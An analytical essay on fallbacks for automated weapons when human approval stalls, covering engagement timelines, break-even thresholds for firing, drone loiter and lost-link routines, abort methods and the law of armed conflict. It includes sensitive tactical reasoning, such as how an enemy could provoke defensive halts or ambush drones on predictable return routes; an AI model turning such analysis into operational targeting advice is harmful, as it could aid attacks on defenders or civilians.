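Ballistic missiles climb high, so radars can often detect them earlier than they can detect sea-skimmers. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT course, puts the flight time of one Iraqi missile type at 3 to 4 minutes and another at 6 to 7 minutes. It estimates 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 to check and identify the target, and 20 to choose a launcher and load the data. By these rough figures, a Patriot crew needs 50 to 100 seconds before it can fire, which leaves between 80 seconds and about 6 minutes for the interceptor's flight and any halt.

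The crew of the USS Carney had much less time when Houthi forces in Yemen fired ballistic missiles at ships in the Red Sea. In Military Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (2024), the ship's commander, Jeremy Robertson, put the time to decide and respond at "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish, which is shorter than the missile's flight.

The worst case at sea is a missile that flies low and at several times the speed of sound. Isegoria's blog post *They both fly low and move fast* quotes a US Navy warning that such missiles may appear above the horizon only 10 seconds before impact. Under the assumptions used for the imagined ship, the crew could not launch in time even without a halt.

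Rockets and mortar shells have short flights. Without air resistance, a projectile fired at 45 degrees lands after √(2 × range ÷ 9.81) seconds, with the range in meters. That is 29 seconds for a mortar shell fired from 4 km away and 45 seconds for a rocket fired from 10 km. The defenders can't use all of that time, because the radar first has to find the projectile and a gun can hit it only near the end of its flight.

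Slow drones usually allow the most time. An attack drone flying at 50 meters per second takes nearly 7 minutes to cover 20 km. But a small quadcopter flying at 20 meters per second arrives in 50 seconds if the crew first notices it 1 km away.

Systems that protect vehicles have the least time. A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 250 meters per second from 100 meters away hits after 0.4 seconds, and an anti-tank missile flying at 300 meters per second from 3 km away hits after 10 seconds. *Armoured Fighting Vehicle Team Performance Prediction against Missile Attacks* (2021) multiplies two probabilities to get the chance that a group of vehicles has defeated a missile: the chance that they have detected it by a given time, and the chance that they have countered it once detected. A halt that leaves the sensors on doesn't reduce the chance of detection, but it stops new attempts to counter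 the missile, so the chance of defeating it cannot rise until the halt ends.

| Threat | Assumed or reported case | Time available | Effect of a 15-second halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic sea-skimmer | First seen at 27.6 km | 92 seconds to impact | Small |
| Supersonic sea-skimmer | First seen at 27.6 km | 35 seconds to impact | Costs one of two shots |
| Very fast sea-skimmer | US Navy warning | As little as 10 seconds to impact | Leaves no shot |
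| Ballistic missile aimed at land | Two Iraqi types | 3 to 7 minutes of flight | Often affordable if tracking continues |
| Ballistic missile aimed at a ship | USS Carney | 9 to 20 seconds to respond | Uses most or all of it |
| Mortar shell | Fired from 4 km | 29 seconds of flight | Probably leaves no shot |
| Attack drone | First seen at 20 km | 400 seconds to impact | Very small |
| Quadcopter | First seen at 1 km | 50 seconds to impact | Uses nearly a third |
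| Rocket-propelled grenade | Fired from 100 m | 0.4 seconds to impact | Leaves no defense |

Halting every weapon for the same length of time would therefore make little sense. Even a one-second halt would leave a vehicle's protection system unable to stop a grenade fired from nearby.

### When there is no time to ask

In its air defense manual, the U.S. Army writes that Avenger and C-RAM engagements "cannot wait for authorizations", so it delegates the authority to engage in advance. This applies to small, slow drones as well as rockets, presumably because crews often detect the drones late.

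To make up for the lost approval step, the manual tells units to make full use of early warning and to fit their plans into the airspace control plan, so that crews know where to expect friendly aircraft. A commander who authorizes some shots in advance for a halted weapon would need to prepare in the same way.

Ballistic missiles pose a different problem, even when their flight lasts several minutes. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for the Army for more than 35 years, wrote in *Patriot Wars* that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too brief for people to control the details directly. He concluded that they need more automation than Patriot's semi-automatic mode provides. A person may have a minute to decide whether to fire, but cannot also calculate where and when the interceptor should meet the missile.

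Hawley criticized Patriot's automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none", with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. A crew that distrusts this mode therefore can't easily use the computer's calculations while making the firing decision itself. If the crew switches to semi-automatic mode, it can still fire at aircraft but loses much of its defense against ballistic missiles.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders found a partial solution after a Patriot unit shot down a British aircraft. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could track targets without firing. Returning the launchers to ready amounted to an order to shoot, because the system could then fire by itself. This contributed to a second fratricide.

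### When firing is better than waiting

Suppose the last moment for a useful shot has come and the captain still hasn't answered. Let p be the chance that the track is hostile, F the loss from hitting a friend or a civilian, and V the loss from letting a real attacker through. Holding fire costs pV on average, because the loss occurs only if the track is hostile. Firing costs (1 − p)F. It is better to fire when pV is larger than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

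p > F / (F + V)

If an interceptor is equally likely to miss a friend and an attacker, its misses reduce the expected harm of firing on a friend and the expected benefit of firing on an attacker by the same proportion. The crew therefore needs the same certainty that a target is hostile as it would if the interceptor never missed. But a large friendly aircraft may be easier to hit than a small missile, in which case the crew should require more certainty before firing.

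Suppose an air base shares a crowded sky with a civilian airport. The crew fears that an unidentified track is a small attack drone that would kill five people, but it could be an airliner carrying 150. Firing would lead to fewer expected deaths only if the probability that the track is hostile were above 150/155, or 97%. Suppose one track in 200 is hostile, and the software labels 99% of hostile tracks and 2% of harmless ones as hostile. Out of 10,000 tracks, it correctly labels about 50 as hostile and wrongly labels 199. A track labeled hostile is therefore hostile only about 20% of the time, so the crew should hold fire.

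In a missile raid on a warship, the crew might expect a hit to kill 30 people, while the worst mistake would be to shoot down a friendly aircraft with two people aboard. The crew should then fire if the chance that a track is hostile exceeds 2/32, or about 6%. If nine tracks in ten are hostile, a track that the same software labels hostile is hostile 99.8% of the time, so the crew should fire. Even if a fault made the software label 20% of harmless tracks as hostile, the figure would still be about 98%. In this example, the crew should halt on discovering the fault if it has spare time, but the fault is not a good reason to hold fire at the last moment.

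All of this depends on whether the raid is real. Hawley reports that two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in the 2003 war were fratricides, so 18% of the targets were friendly. The warship's 6% threshold would have allowed fire even at those odds. Someone who finds that unacceptable could give F a higher value, for example because allied pilots may refuse to fly near a battery that shoots at them. But better identification would help more than a different threshold.

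Crews may also overestimate V. Bertuccelli compared the thousands of deaths that could result from failing to launch with fewer than ten from hitting a friendly aircraft. With 1,000 and ten deaths, the threshold is about 1%, so a crew would fire at almost any suspicious track. He linked the pressure on Patriot crews partly to warnings of nuclear, biological or chemical attack. A conventional warhead that lands in the desert would cause a much smaller loss. He also conjectured, without testing it, that crews did not require stronger evidence after learning that their radars showed false targets.

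Before the last moment, the crew should compare firing now with waiting for an answer. In the supersonic example, if the track is hostile, a 15-second wait raises the chance of being hit from 9% to 30%, an expected loss of 21% of V. With 30 lives at stake, the expected loss from waiting is 6.3 lives instead of 30, so the probability of a hostile track needed to justify firing immediately rises from 6% to 24%. This assumes that the captain's answer would settle whether the track is hostile, and that a shot at a friend would hit. If a shorter wait would not reduce the number of shots available, the crew should wait whenever it has a real doubt.

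The rule treats every death as a number to weigh, while the law of armed conflict gives civilians protection that a commander cannot override by expecting larger losses on her own side. The rule therefore does not replace the law, but it is still useful for checking a fallback, because a commander who orders a weapon to hold fire has implicitly accepted some value for F and V.

### Can a machine take the first hit?

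Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that uncrewed weapons can act with more restraint than soldiers. A frightened soldier may shoot at an approaching person because waiting could be fatal. A robot does not need to protect itself above all else, so its designers can make it wait until the other side's intentions are clear, even if waiting gets it destroyed.

The break-even rule favors holding fire when a weapon protects only itself. V, the loss if the weapon wrongly holds fire, is then only the price of a machine, while F, the loss if it wrongly fires, may be a death, so the threshold comes close to 100%. Once someone has shot at the weapon, p, the probability that the target is hostile, also rises sharply. The owner needs extra machines to make up for those lost by holding fire.

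The argument for holding fire is much weaker when the weapon protects other people. Losing the imagined ship's gun could be tolerable, but V is the expected number of deaths on the ship. A missile's first hit may be the whole attack, so a defense that waits for it has failed. The same applies to an uncrewed gun guarding a barracks.

A weapon with nobody near it may still be protecting people indirectly. If it is the only defense on one side of a base, losing it opens a gap for the next attacker, and V should include what that attacker might do. An enemy who knows that a machine will always wait for the first hit can also choose when and how to strike, and can try to destroy the machine with that hit.

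Arkin's idea can still help protect people if commanders apply the restraint to an uncrewed boat, sent several kilometers ahead of the ship with orders not to fire first. If an attacker shoots at the boat, the ship's crew learns that the approaching tracks are hostile while there is still time to fire. This works against aircraft and boats that have to reveal their intentions as they come closer, but a missile that ignores the boat and flies on toward the ship gives the crew no such evidence.

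### Making a halt cheaper

The most direct remedy is to gain time by detecting the missile earlier. A radar 80 meters above the sea would detect the missile flying at 5 meters from 46 km away instead of 27.6, which adds 23 seconds against the supersonic missile. Few ships have masts that tall, but a radar on an aircraft at 1,000 meters would detect it from almost 140 km, giving 174 seconds of warning. The ship can use that time for a halt. To fire earlier as well, it needs interceptors that can attack targets beyond its own horizon.

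Faster interceptors also let a crew wait longer before firing. Boord and Hoffman consider a missile flying at the speed of sound that a radar detects 56 km away. An interceptor of the same speed meets it about 26 km from the defender, after a flight of 76 seconds. An interceptor three times as fast would reach the same point in about 25 seconds, so the crew could hold fire for another 50 seconds and still hit the missile there.

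Halting one layer of a defense lets fewer missiles through if another layer keeps firing. Suppose the imagined ship's gun destroys half of the missiles that get past the interceptors. Leakage is then 4.5% without a halt, 15% after a 15-second halt of the interceptors, and 50% if the interceptors never fire. If neither layer fires, leakage is 100%. The officer should therefore leave the gun running unless it shares the fault. If both layers use the same faulty classification, keeping the gun on means accepting the risk that made her stop the interceptors.

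The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) recommends combining different weapons and sensors so that one covers the weaknesses of another. For example, an aircraft that flies low to avoid Patriot may come within reach of an Avenger. The same principle would help with halts, provided that the layers differ in how they identify targets as well as in range.

The last layer of defense has very little time to work. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea. The missile came within a mile before the ship's Phalanx gun fired at it, according to *US Navy Ship Has Close Call With Houthi Missile* (2024) on the opinion site RedState. The official statement quoted there confirms the interception but not the distance. At 300 meters per second, a missile covers a mile in about 5 seconds. If a ship depends on its gun during a halt, the gun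 must already have permission to fire.

A crew can also be the backup, aiming and firing weapons by hand while the automatic mode is off. In the simple model, a crew facing one supersonic missile would still get two shots if it needed 20 seconds to launch by hand instead of 10, and one shot if it needed 30. An automatic system that held fire for 25 seconds would get none. But people who can handle one missile may not be able to handle ten, which is why the imagined ship was in automatic mode.

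Crews also lose the ability to take over if they rarely practice. Hawley reports that after the 2003 fratricides, an Army general described Patriot crews' work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley concluded that the Army had not prepared its operators to supervise automation. A fallback that relies on manual fire needs regular drills in which the automatic mode stops without warning. Robertson, the Carney's commander, told reporters that he needed complete confidence in his officers, watch teams and systems, according to Task & Purpose.

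Shelter also makes holding fire less dangerous, because a hit kills fewer people. The Army's short-range manual calls passive measures, such as warning, dispersal and hardened buildings, the commander's first line of defense. If an alarm at the start of a halt sent people into shelters and cut the expected deaths from 30 to six, the warship's threshold for firing would rise from 6% to 25%, so the crew could require much better evidence before it fired. A land base can shelter people more easily than a ship can, and no alarm helps much when it gives only a few seconds' warning.

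### Provoked halts

An enemy who can cause a halt does not need to defeat the interceptors. In the supersonic example, an attacker would have to fire about 33 missiles to expect three hits if the ship does not halt, but only ten if it halts for 15 seconds. Needing about 23 fewer missiles gives the attacker a strong incentive to find out what makes the defense stop.

Ousborne described how missile developers had repeatedly found weaknesses in ship defenses and designed weapons to exploit them, such as missiles that fly below the radar's view. The Army expects opponents to jam and deceive its sensors and to combine different threats in a single attack. None of this shows that anyone has deliberately provoked a halt, but an enemy would have reason to exploit any predictable rule for stopping, for example by deliberately showing unusual things to a defense that shuts down whenever its software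 reports something unusual.

Commanders could respond by making halts harder to order, but this would leave the crew with less protection against real faults. A better response is to limit what the enemy gains from a halt, for example by stopping fire only at the suspicious track or similar tracks. A fallback that still permits fire at a clear attacker also reduces this gain, although the enemy may then try to make a friendly aircraft look like an attacker.

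## What does it cost to loiter, return or abort?

A weapon that moves has more ways to wait than a gun on a ship's deck. It can circle, go home or break off its attack while a person decides, but each option uses fuel, exposes it to enemy fire or loses the target. American nuclear bomber crews faced this problem in the 1950s, when they might have had to set off for the Soviet Union before anyone knew whether a warning of attack was real.

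### Bombers that turned back without an order

The U.S. Air Force wanted its bombers in the air before Soviet weapons could hit their bases, without letting a false alarm start a war. The State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* reproduces the head of the Air Force's 1958 explanation of the solution to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crews would take off and fly toward their targets, then turn back at a set point on the route unless they had received a "go" word. The Air Force called this "Fail Safe" and later "positive control".

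According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, the turning point for Strategic Air Command (SAC) bombers changed with every mission, and a crew that received the order to go on still had to check it with its base. The pilot and two other crewmen had to authenticate the coded signal, according to Time's *SAC's Deadly Daily Dozen*.

Bomber crews were to turn back if they heard nothing, because radio messages sometimes fail to arrive. In the Air Force's tests, the "go" word reached 95% of the aircraft, so in a real war about five bombers in every hundred would have turned back by mistake, weakening the attack. If crews had instead gone on unless recalled, and the recall had also reached 95%, a false alarm would have sent five bombers in every hundred on to attack the Soviet Union, which could have started a nuclear war.

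The chief of staff expected the new early-warning radars to pick up false targets and cause false alarms. He pointed out that nobody could turn back a missile, so he was willing to launch only bombers on an uncertain warning.

The rule's weakness is that an enemy can send the bombers home by jamming the radio. The Air Force expected better equipment to bring the 95% close to 100%. SAC also kept a general in the air in a converted tanker, in case an attack destroyed its command posts on the ground. An Army air defense battery that loses contact keeps fighting instead, but it is defending people who may already be under attack.

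Keeping the bombers ready was expensive. At first the crews waited on the ground. SAC had 11% of its 1,528 bombers and 766 tankers on alert in 1957 and 33% by 1960, according to Air Force Magazine's *Scramble* (2015). SAC then began keeping some bombers in the air. In a 1958 test called Head Start, nuclear-armed B-52s flew continuously from Maine over Canada and Greenland for three months, refueling on the way, according to the National Security Archive.

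Regular patrols of this kind ran from 1961 to 1968 and led to several serious accidents, including two outside the United States. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker while refueling near the Spanish village of Palomares. Seven of the eleven people on the two aircraft died, and the Americans had to recover one of the B-52's bombs from the sea at a depth of 870 meters. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four thermonuclear bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland, killing one of the crew.

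The chief of staff had written that bombers could take off "without the slightest risk should the alert prove to be false". He meant the risk of starting a war, and no bomber started one. But armed aircraft can crash while they wait, and a fallback that keeps them in the air longer raises that risk.

### How long a drone can loiter

Suppose a drone has fuel for 30 minutes of flight and needs 12 of them to get home. It can circle for at most 18 minutes, or less if its commander wants a reserve. Wind changes this limit. At 100 km/h, the 12-minute trip home covers 20 km. Against a 25 km/h headwind it takes 16 minutes, which leaves only 14 for waiting. A drone with a fixed 18-minute timer would run out of fuel before reaching its base, so the software has to keep recalculating the limit from the actual fuel, distance and wind.

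If the drone is supposed to attack once it has approval, it has less time than that. Say the target is 4 minutes farther out and the drone will come home after firing a missile. It needs 4 minutes to reach the target and 16 to get home, so the approval has to arrive within 10 minutes. Between minutes 10 and 18, the drone can still get home, but not if it attacks first. An operator whose screen showed only the 18-minute limit might approve the attack at minute 15 and lose the drone.

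Commanders can extend the wait by sending replacement drones. If each drone carries 60 minutes of fuel, flies 12 minutes each way and needs 24 minutes on the ground between flights, it spends 36 minutes of every 84 in the waiting area, so keeping one there continuously takes three drones.

A drone can also be shot down while it circles. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in May that the United States had lost nearly 40 aircraft in the war with Iran, including an estimated two dozen MQ-9 Reapers, the large armed drones that the Air Force uses for long patrols. It put the price of a Reaper at $30 million. The estimate does not separate circling drones from those in transit, so it does not give the risk of loitering. If, for example, enemy fire destroyed 1% of the remaining circling drones every minute, it would destroy 17% of them during an 18-minute wait and 5% during a 5-minute wait. Circling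 farther from the enemy lowers the risk but lengthens the flight to the target.

The target may leave while the drone waits. A truck at 60 km/h can be anywhere within 5 km after 5 minutes, an area of about 80 square kilometers. After 18 minutes the area is more than 1,000 square kilometers. Roads narrow the search, but the area still grows with the square of the time. A halted drone should therefore normally keep its cameras on and follow the target, unless the fault is in the tracking itself. If the truck drives away from the drone's base, following it shortens the time the drone can wait.

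### Flying home without a link

Current American policy on autonomous weapons does not specify what a drone must do when it loses its link, but the Air Force's large drones have a routine for it. A Reaper's crew stores a route, called the emergency mission, on the aircraft. The aircraft starts to fly this route when it loses the *uplink*, the signal that carries the crew's commands. A separate signal, the *downlink*, shows the crew what the aircraft is doing.

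The stored route can be out of date. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* describes a flight on 6 May 2017 in which one crew controlled a Reaper by satellite and then handed it to a second crew near the airfield for landing. The second crew's pilot tried and failed to send the aircraft a new emergency mission. About 20 minutes later, another Reaper on the ground, transmitting at high power, drowned out the downlink. The landing crew followed its procedures and cut the uplink so that the aircraft would fly its emergency mission and come back.

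The Reaper still had the first crew's route, which it did not have enough fuel to complete. It followed that route away from the airfield with its transmitters off and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the crew lost the downlink. The accident hurt nobody but cost the Air Force $10.3 million. The first crew could not take over again because the landing crew had also switched off the satellite modem early, a common practice that freed the first crew for other work.

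The pilot had reason to think the update had worked. The recording confirms that one of his screens briefly showed a message that the emergency mission was transmitting. But that message did not prove that the aircraft had received the mission. When a weapon is sent a new fallback, it should report which one it has stored, and the display should keep showing it.

A drone that follows its return route may still fail to land. In August 2021, a workstation froze while a crew was flying an RQ-4B Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. The aircraft flew back on its programmed route but did not descend as planned and crashed in a field. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* attributes the crash to the pilot, who had not disconnected the ground station from the aircraft before the aircraft reached the start of its approach.

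Taking back control can be dangerous too. In March 2016 the crew of an MQ-1B Predator, an older and smaller armed drone, lost the link, regained control and then misjudged the flight control settings, and the aircraft crashed, according to Air Combat Command. In a later accident in Nevada, a Reaper lost its uplink as it touched down and automatically took off again to go around. The U.S. Air Force found that the crew had not carried out its go-around procedure or checked the throttle and pitch settings, and the aircraft stalled. Both crews had controls set for a situation that no longer existed, and someone who re-approves a halted weapon could make the same mistake. The display should therefore first show where the weapon is and what it will do once it resumes.

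Some drones that lose their link never return. A Predator disappeared in September 2017 about 16 hours into a mission, and Aviation Today (2019) reported that the U.S. Air Force still did not know where it was. Another vanished over Afghanistan about 19 hours into a planned 22-hour flight. The Air Force presumed it had crashed but found no wreckage. Investigators did not establish in either case why the crew could not restore the link.

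These cases all come from accident investigations, which leave out the flights on which the routine worked, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. They do show that returning depends on an up-to-date route, enough fuel, working navigation and a crew that knows what the aircraft is doing.

If a drone always flies home the same way after losing its link, an enemy who has watched earlier flights can jam the link and wait along the route. Commanders can vary the route, but air traffic controllers and friendly air defenders need to know it, or they may mistake a silent aircraft for an attacker. Jamming can also block the satellite signals a drone navigates by. Ukrainian soldiers found that Anduril's Ghost, a reconnaissance drone, struggled with such jamming, according to a Reuters report summarized in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. A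 drone that loses both its link and its position may be unable to find its way home.

Returning also brings the weapon closer to the people who launched it. If the operator halted a drone because it was choosing the wrong targets, the drone should hold fire on the way back, since it may fly over friendly troops.

### Breaking off an attack

An abort works only if the order arrives early enough for the munition to turn away. Suppose the operator takes 2 seconds to notice a mistake and react, and the signal takes 1 second to reach the munition. A munition that flies at 50 meters per second and can turn with a sideways acceleration of twice gravity must start its turn about 125 meters before the target, or 2.5 seconds before impact, to miss by 50 meters. The mistake therefore has to be apparent to the operator at least 5.5 seconds before impact, when the munition is 275 meters away.

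For a fast interceptor, the last moment to abort comes a similar number of seconds before impact, but much farther from the target. At 900 meters per second, turning at 30 times the acceleration of gravity, the interceptor needs 0.6 seconds to miss a fixed point by 50 meters. With the same delays, the last moment to abort is 3.6 seconds before impact, when the interceptor is still 3.2 km away. On the imagined ship, whose interceptor flew for 11.5 seconds, the officer would have less than 8 seconds after launch to abort. An interceptor that explodes near its target instead of hitting it would have to turn away sooner.

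The Army's hold fire order requires a unit to stop its missiles in flight if it technically can, but doesn't specify how. The main methods have different consequences on the ground.

| Method | What the munition needs | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruct | A link or an automatic trigger, and a charge that can break it up | Falling debris, spread over a wide area |
| Deactivation | A fuze that it can make safe in flight | A whole munition that hits the ground, with explosive that someone has to clear |
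| Flight to a safe area | Fuel, navigation and an empty area chosen beforehand | A crash or explosion away from people, if it gets there |

Self-destruct takes the least time, but the debris keeps moving forward. If a drone flying level at 50 meters per second blows up at a height of 500 meters, the pieces fall for about 10 seconds and, without air resistance, would land about 500 meters farther on. Air slows light fragments much sooner, but an engine may travel most of that distance. An operator who wants to protect a building has to destroy the drone well before it gets there, and should know what lies under the debris's path.

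Deactivation prevents the explosion but not the impact. Defense News (2026) gives a maximum takeoff weight of 180 pounds, about 82 kg, for the LUCAS, an American one-way attack drone. At 50 meters per second, an object of that weight has about as much kinetic energy as a one-ton car at 50 km/h. An enemy could also recover the explosive or the electronics.

Flying to a safe area does the least damage if the munition has the fuel to get there. But the area has to be empty when the munition arrives, which is hard to guarantee for an hour-long flight planned the day before. A munition that has lost navigation cannot find the area, so it needs one of the other methods.

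### Launching first and deciding later

Some newer interceptors let a crew launch first and decide later whether to strike. Anduril's Roadrunner, presented in 2023, is a small jet-powered aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Roadrunner-M, the version with an explosive warhead, can circle while an operator examines the target. Anduril says that if the operator decides against a strike, the aircraft flies to a chosen place, lands and can fly again after refueling (Breaking Defense, 2023).

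The arrangement resembles positive control, because the crew launches the interceptor on a suspicion and a second decision determines whether it attacks. This lets the crew think while the interceptor is on its way. If the interceptor flies at 250 meters per second and launches 10 seconds after the imagined ship detects the subsonic missile 27.6 km away, the two meet about 45 seconds after launch, 11 km from the ship. The captain can use most of that time to decide. If the crew instead keeps the interceptor on deck for another 45 seconds, the meeting point is only 5 km out. The speed is an assumption, since Anduril has said only that Roadrunner reaches high subsonic speeds. No figures for its range or loiter time are public, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*.

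Recovering interceptors can also save money, depending on how many launches end in an attack. The War Zone's *Coyote, Roadrunner Loitering Drone Interceptors To Arm U.S. Navy Destroyers* gives a reported price of about $100,000 for Coyote Block 2, a Raytheon interceptor that can loiter but not return, and a price in the low hundreds of thousands for Roadrunner-M. If a ship launches at ten suspicious tracks and only one is hostile, ten Coyotes cost $1 million. If Roadrunners cost $300,000 each and 90% of those recalled land safely, the ship loses an average of 1.9 of them, worth $570,000. Under the same assumptions, Coyotes become cheaper when more than about a quarter of launches end in an attack. These sums leave out fuel and repairs.

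Independent evidence for Roadrunner is thin. Bloomberg watched a demonstration in Nevada in November 2023, summarized by The War Zone, in which an operator marked a target drone as hostile, launched a Roadrunner-M and then gave a separate order to engage. A sensor on the interceptor registered a successful interception without an explosion, so the aircraft could return and land. Bloomberg therefore saw the delayed order and the landing, but not a shootdown. Brose said that Anduril had also recalled and recovered a Roadrunner in testing, but this is the company's own claim.

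The Navy has since taken it to sea. *Commercial cruise missile deployed on Navy destroyer, potential pathway to new capacity* (Sherman, 2025) reported its first known use aboard a ship, during an assessment on the destroyer USS The Sullivans in the Red Sea. The Navy also planned to put Roadrunner and Coyote on destroyers accompanying the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford, but The War Zone later could not readily see Roadrunner launchers in photographs of those ships. *U.S. Navy Installs More Counter-UAS Systems On Destroyers* (Everstine) reports that by 2026 the Navy had installed the two systems on four destroyers after "some real-world successes in the Middle East". Those successes may all have come from Coyote, which the Army had already used in combat.

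In September 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) announced funding for more work on interceptors from Anduril and Zone 5 before a live-fire test in the summer of 2026. No result appears to be public yet. In June 2026 the State Department approved a sale of Anduril equipment to Kuwait, including Roadrunner-M, for an estimated $1.98 billion (Binnie, 2026, *US approves Anduril C-UAS sale to Kuwait*). The sale is evidence of demand, but it provides little evidence of how often a recalled interceptor lands safely.

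The crew also needs a working link to use the extra time. If the link fails, the interceptor should return without attacking, as the bombers did, and the ship loses that chance to stop the target. An enemy could also send cheap decoys to draw the interceptors out, then attack while they are landing or refueling. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said that landing, refueling and taking off again takes a couple of minutes. A subsonic missile needs less time than that to reach the imagined ship from the ship's radar horizon. Every recovery also brings an explosive warhead back toward the ship's deck.

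### Ships, ground robots and one-way weapons

"Loiter" and "return" describe aircraft well, but they mean little for some other weapons.

| Weapon | Can it wait where it is? | Can it return? |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable armed drone | Yes, until it needs the remaining fuel to get home | Yes, with navigation and a place to land |
| One-way attack drone | Only if it can circle, and only until the fuel runs out | No |
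| Ordinary interceptor missile | No | No |
| Crewed warship | Yes, for days | Yes, but too slowly to escape a missile |
| Drone boat | Yes, though it drifts if its engine stops | Yes, unless its operators sent it on a one-way mission |
| Ground robot | Yes, parked | Yes, if the route is still open |
| Fixed gun | It has no alternative | No |

Leaving would not help the imagined ship, because at 30 knots it covers less than a kilometer in a minute and a missile can turn to follow it.

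Ground robots are the easiest to stop. One can park for hours with its engine off, where it uses little energy and can't fall on anyone. But the enemy may capture it, or it may block a road others need. Returning may be riskier than staying, because the robot has to drive back without a person watching for civilians or friendly vehicles.

A boat that stops stays afloat but drifts with the current. The Daily Upside, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software automatically went idle in May 2025 because they had not followed their instructions. Going idle automatically is a sensible fallback in open water. But in a current of one meter per second, an idle boat drifts 1.8 km in half an hour, which could take it into a shipping lane or toward a hostile coast.

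The same machine can need different fallbacks on different missions. In June 2026, Corsair drone boats helped rescue two crew members of an American Apache helicopter off Oman, according to Janes. *American Sea Drones See Combat Debut* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reported that in July the U.S. military sent three Corsairs into the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas as one-way weapons, the first American use of sea drones in combat. A boat on the rescue could go home if it lost its link, but one carrying explosives into an enemy harbor might not have the fuel to return, and its owners might not want it back in their port. Commanders should therefore set the fallback for each mission rather than for each type of machine.

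### Reversible and irreversible choices

Loitering is usually the best way to start a short wait, because the commander can still choose between attacking, returning and aborting. But the choice becomes harder to reverse as the fuel runs down. If the drone in the earlier example, with 30 minutes of fuel, starts for home after 4 minutes, it can turn around during the next 3 minutes and still attack and get back. If approval comes later than that, the commander has to give up either the drone or the attack. Designers can calculate this deadline in advance and show it to whoever has to decide.

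Waiting can also do harm. A one-way drone might have 5 minutes of fuel left and no answer from its operator. If it is over empty fields now but will be over a town when the fuel runs out, destroying it immediately is better than waiting, even though this may mean losing a good target. For such a weapon, the deadline for re-approval should depend on where it can come down safely, and that deadline may be well before the fuel runs out.

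Under positive control, a bomber crew that received no attack order turned back, because a later order could send the bomber out again but could not undo a strike. The same rule suits a drone halted on its way to attack. It does not settle what a weapon defending people should do, because letting a missile through while waiting for an order is also irreversible.

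## Can a rule tell defensive fire from offensive fire?

A machine can follow a defensive-fire rule fairly well if it may shoot only at missiles, rockets and shells already headed for something it protects. The rule becomes much less reliable when it also covers aircraft, people or launchers, because the same movement can be an attack, a landing or a retreat. A commander who limits a halted weapon to self-defense must therefore still decide what it may shoot at and whom or what it may defend.

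### Whom the weapon defends

"Defensive" fire can mean protecting a single gun or destroying a launcher far inland. The imagined ship could face all of these cases.

| What the weapon defends | Example | What the machine has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | A drone dives on the gun | Its own position |
| Its unit | A missile heads for the ship's bridge | The position and size of the ship |
| Other forces | A missile passes the ship on its way to a tanker 6 km away | Where the tanker is, and whether the order covers it |
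| An area | An aircraft enters a 20 km circle around the ship | Who has permission to be there |
| Anyone, by striking a launcher before it fires | A truck on the coast raises its missile | What the truck's crew will do next |
| Anyone, by striking a launcher after it fires | The same truck reloads or drives away | Where the shot came from, and whether another will follow |

The gun's own sensors can supply most of the information it needs in the first two cases. In the others it needs information from elsewhere, and for the launchers it also needs a prediction of what people will do.

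American guidance does not settle how many of these cases count as self-defense. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) describes self-defense as forces using their own weapons against a direct attack or the threat of one, and says this "may or may not extend to defense of others". The answer normally comes from special instructions for each operation. The Air Force labels the paper non-authoritative, but the paper cites joint doctrine on this point. A crew unsure whether defending a nearby tanker counts as self-defense can ask its headquarters, or use its judgment if the radio is dead, but a halted gun can only apply instructions already stored in it.

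Air defenders have a planning tool, the *defended asset list*, that could supply this information. The U.S. Army ranks places and forces by how important they are, how vulnerable they are and how likely the enemy is to attack them. The joint commander then decides which of them to defend with the available weapons, and those go on the list. A fallback could refer to a similar list. But the rankings change during a campaign and ships move, so an old list could leave a tanker undefended or send interceptors to protect empty sea.

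The Army handles launchers differently from missiles in flight. Its air defenders carry out the defense against missiles, but they nominate launchers as targets for "attack operations", which the Army classes as part of offensive counterair. A commander who lets a halted air defense weapon strike launchers and calls this self-defense would be giving it a task that the Army usually decides on separately.

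### What the law counts as an attack

The law of armed conflict holds defensive fire to the same standard as offensive fire. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks in Article 49(1) as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Under this definition, shooting down a drone as it dives on a barracks is an attack, and the people who use the gun have the same duties as in any other attack.

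- Distinction: they may aim only at military targets.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage.
- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and choose methods that limit harm to civilians.

Defenders usually have less time, so they can feasibly take fewer precautions. A crew with ten seconds cannot call the nearest airport, but a crew with five minutes may have to. The duty to avoid excessive harm also covers falling debris, which matters for a gun that fires over a town.

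Article 57 of the Protocol requires those in charge to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. An officer who stops a weapon because a track looks like an airliner is doing what the Article requires. A self-defense-only fallback should therefore not allow the weapon to fire at that track just because it keeps flying toward the ship, since the officer already knew it was approaching when she stopped the weapon. New evidence has to resolve her doubts, such as the track releasing a weapon.

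The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, although it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding custom. The Protocol's rules on attacks also mainly protect civilians on land, so when a ship fires at aircraft over open water, many of the applicable rules come from the customary law of naval and air warfare.

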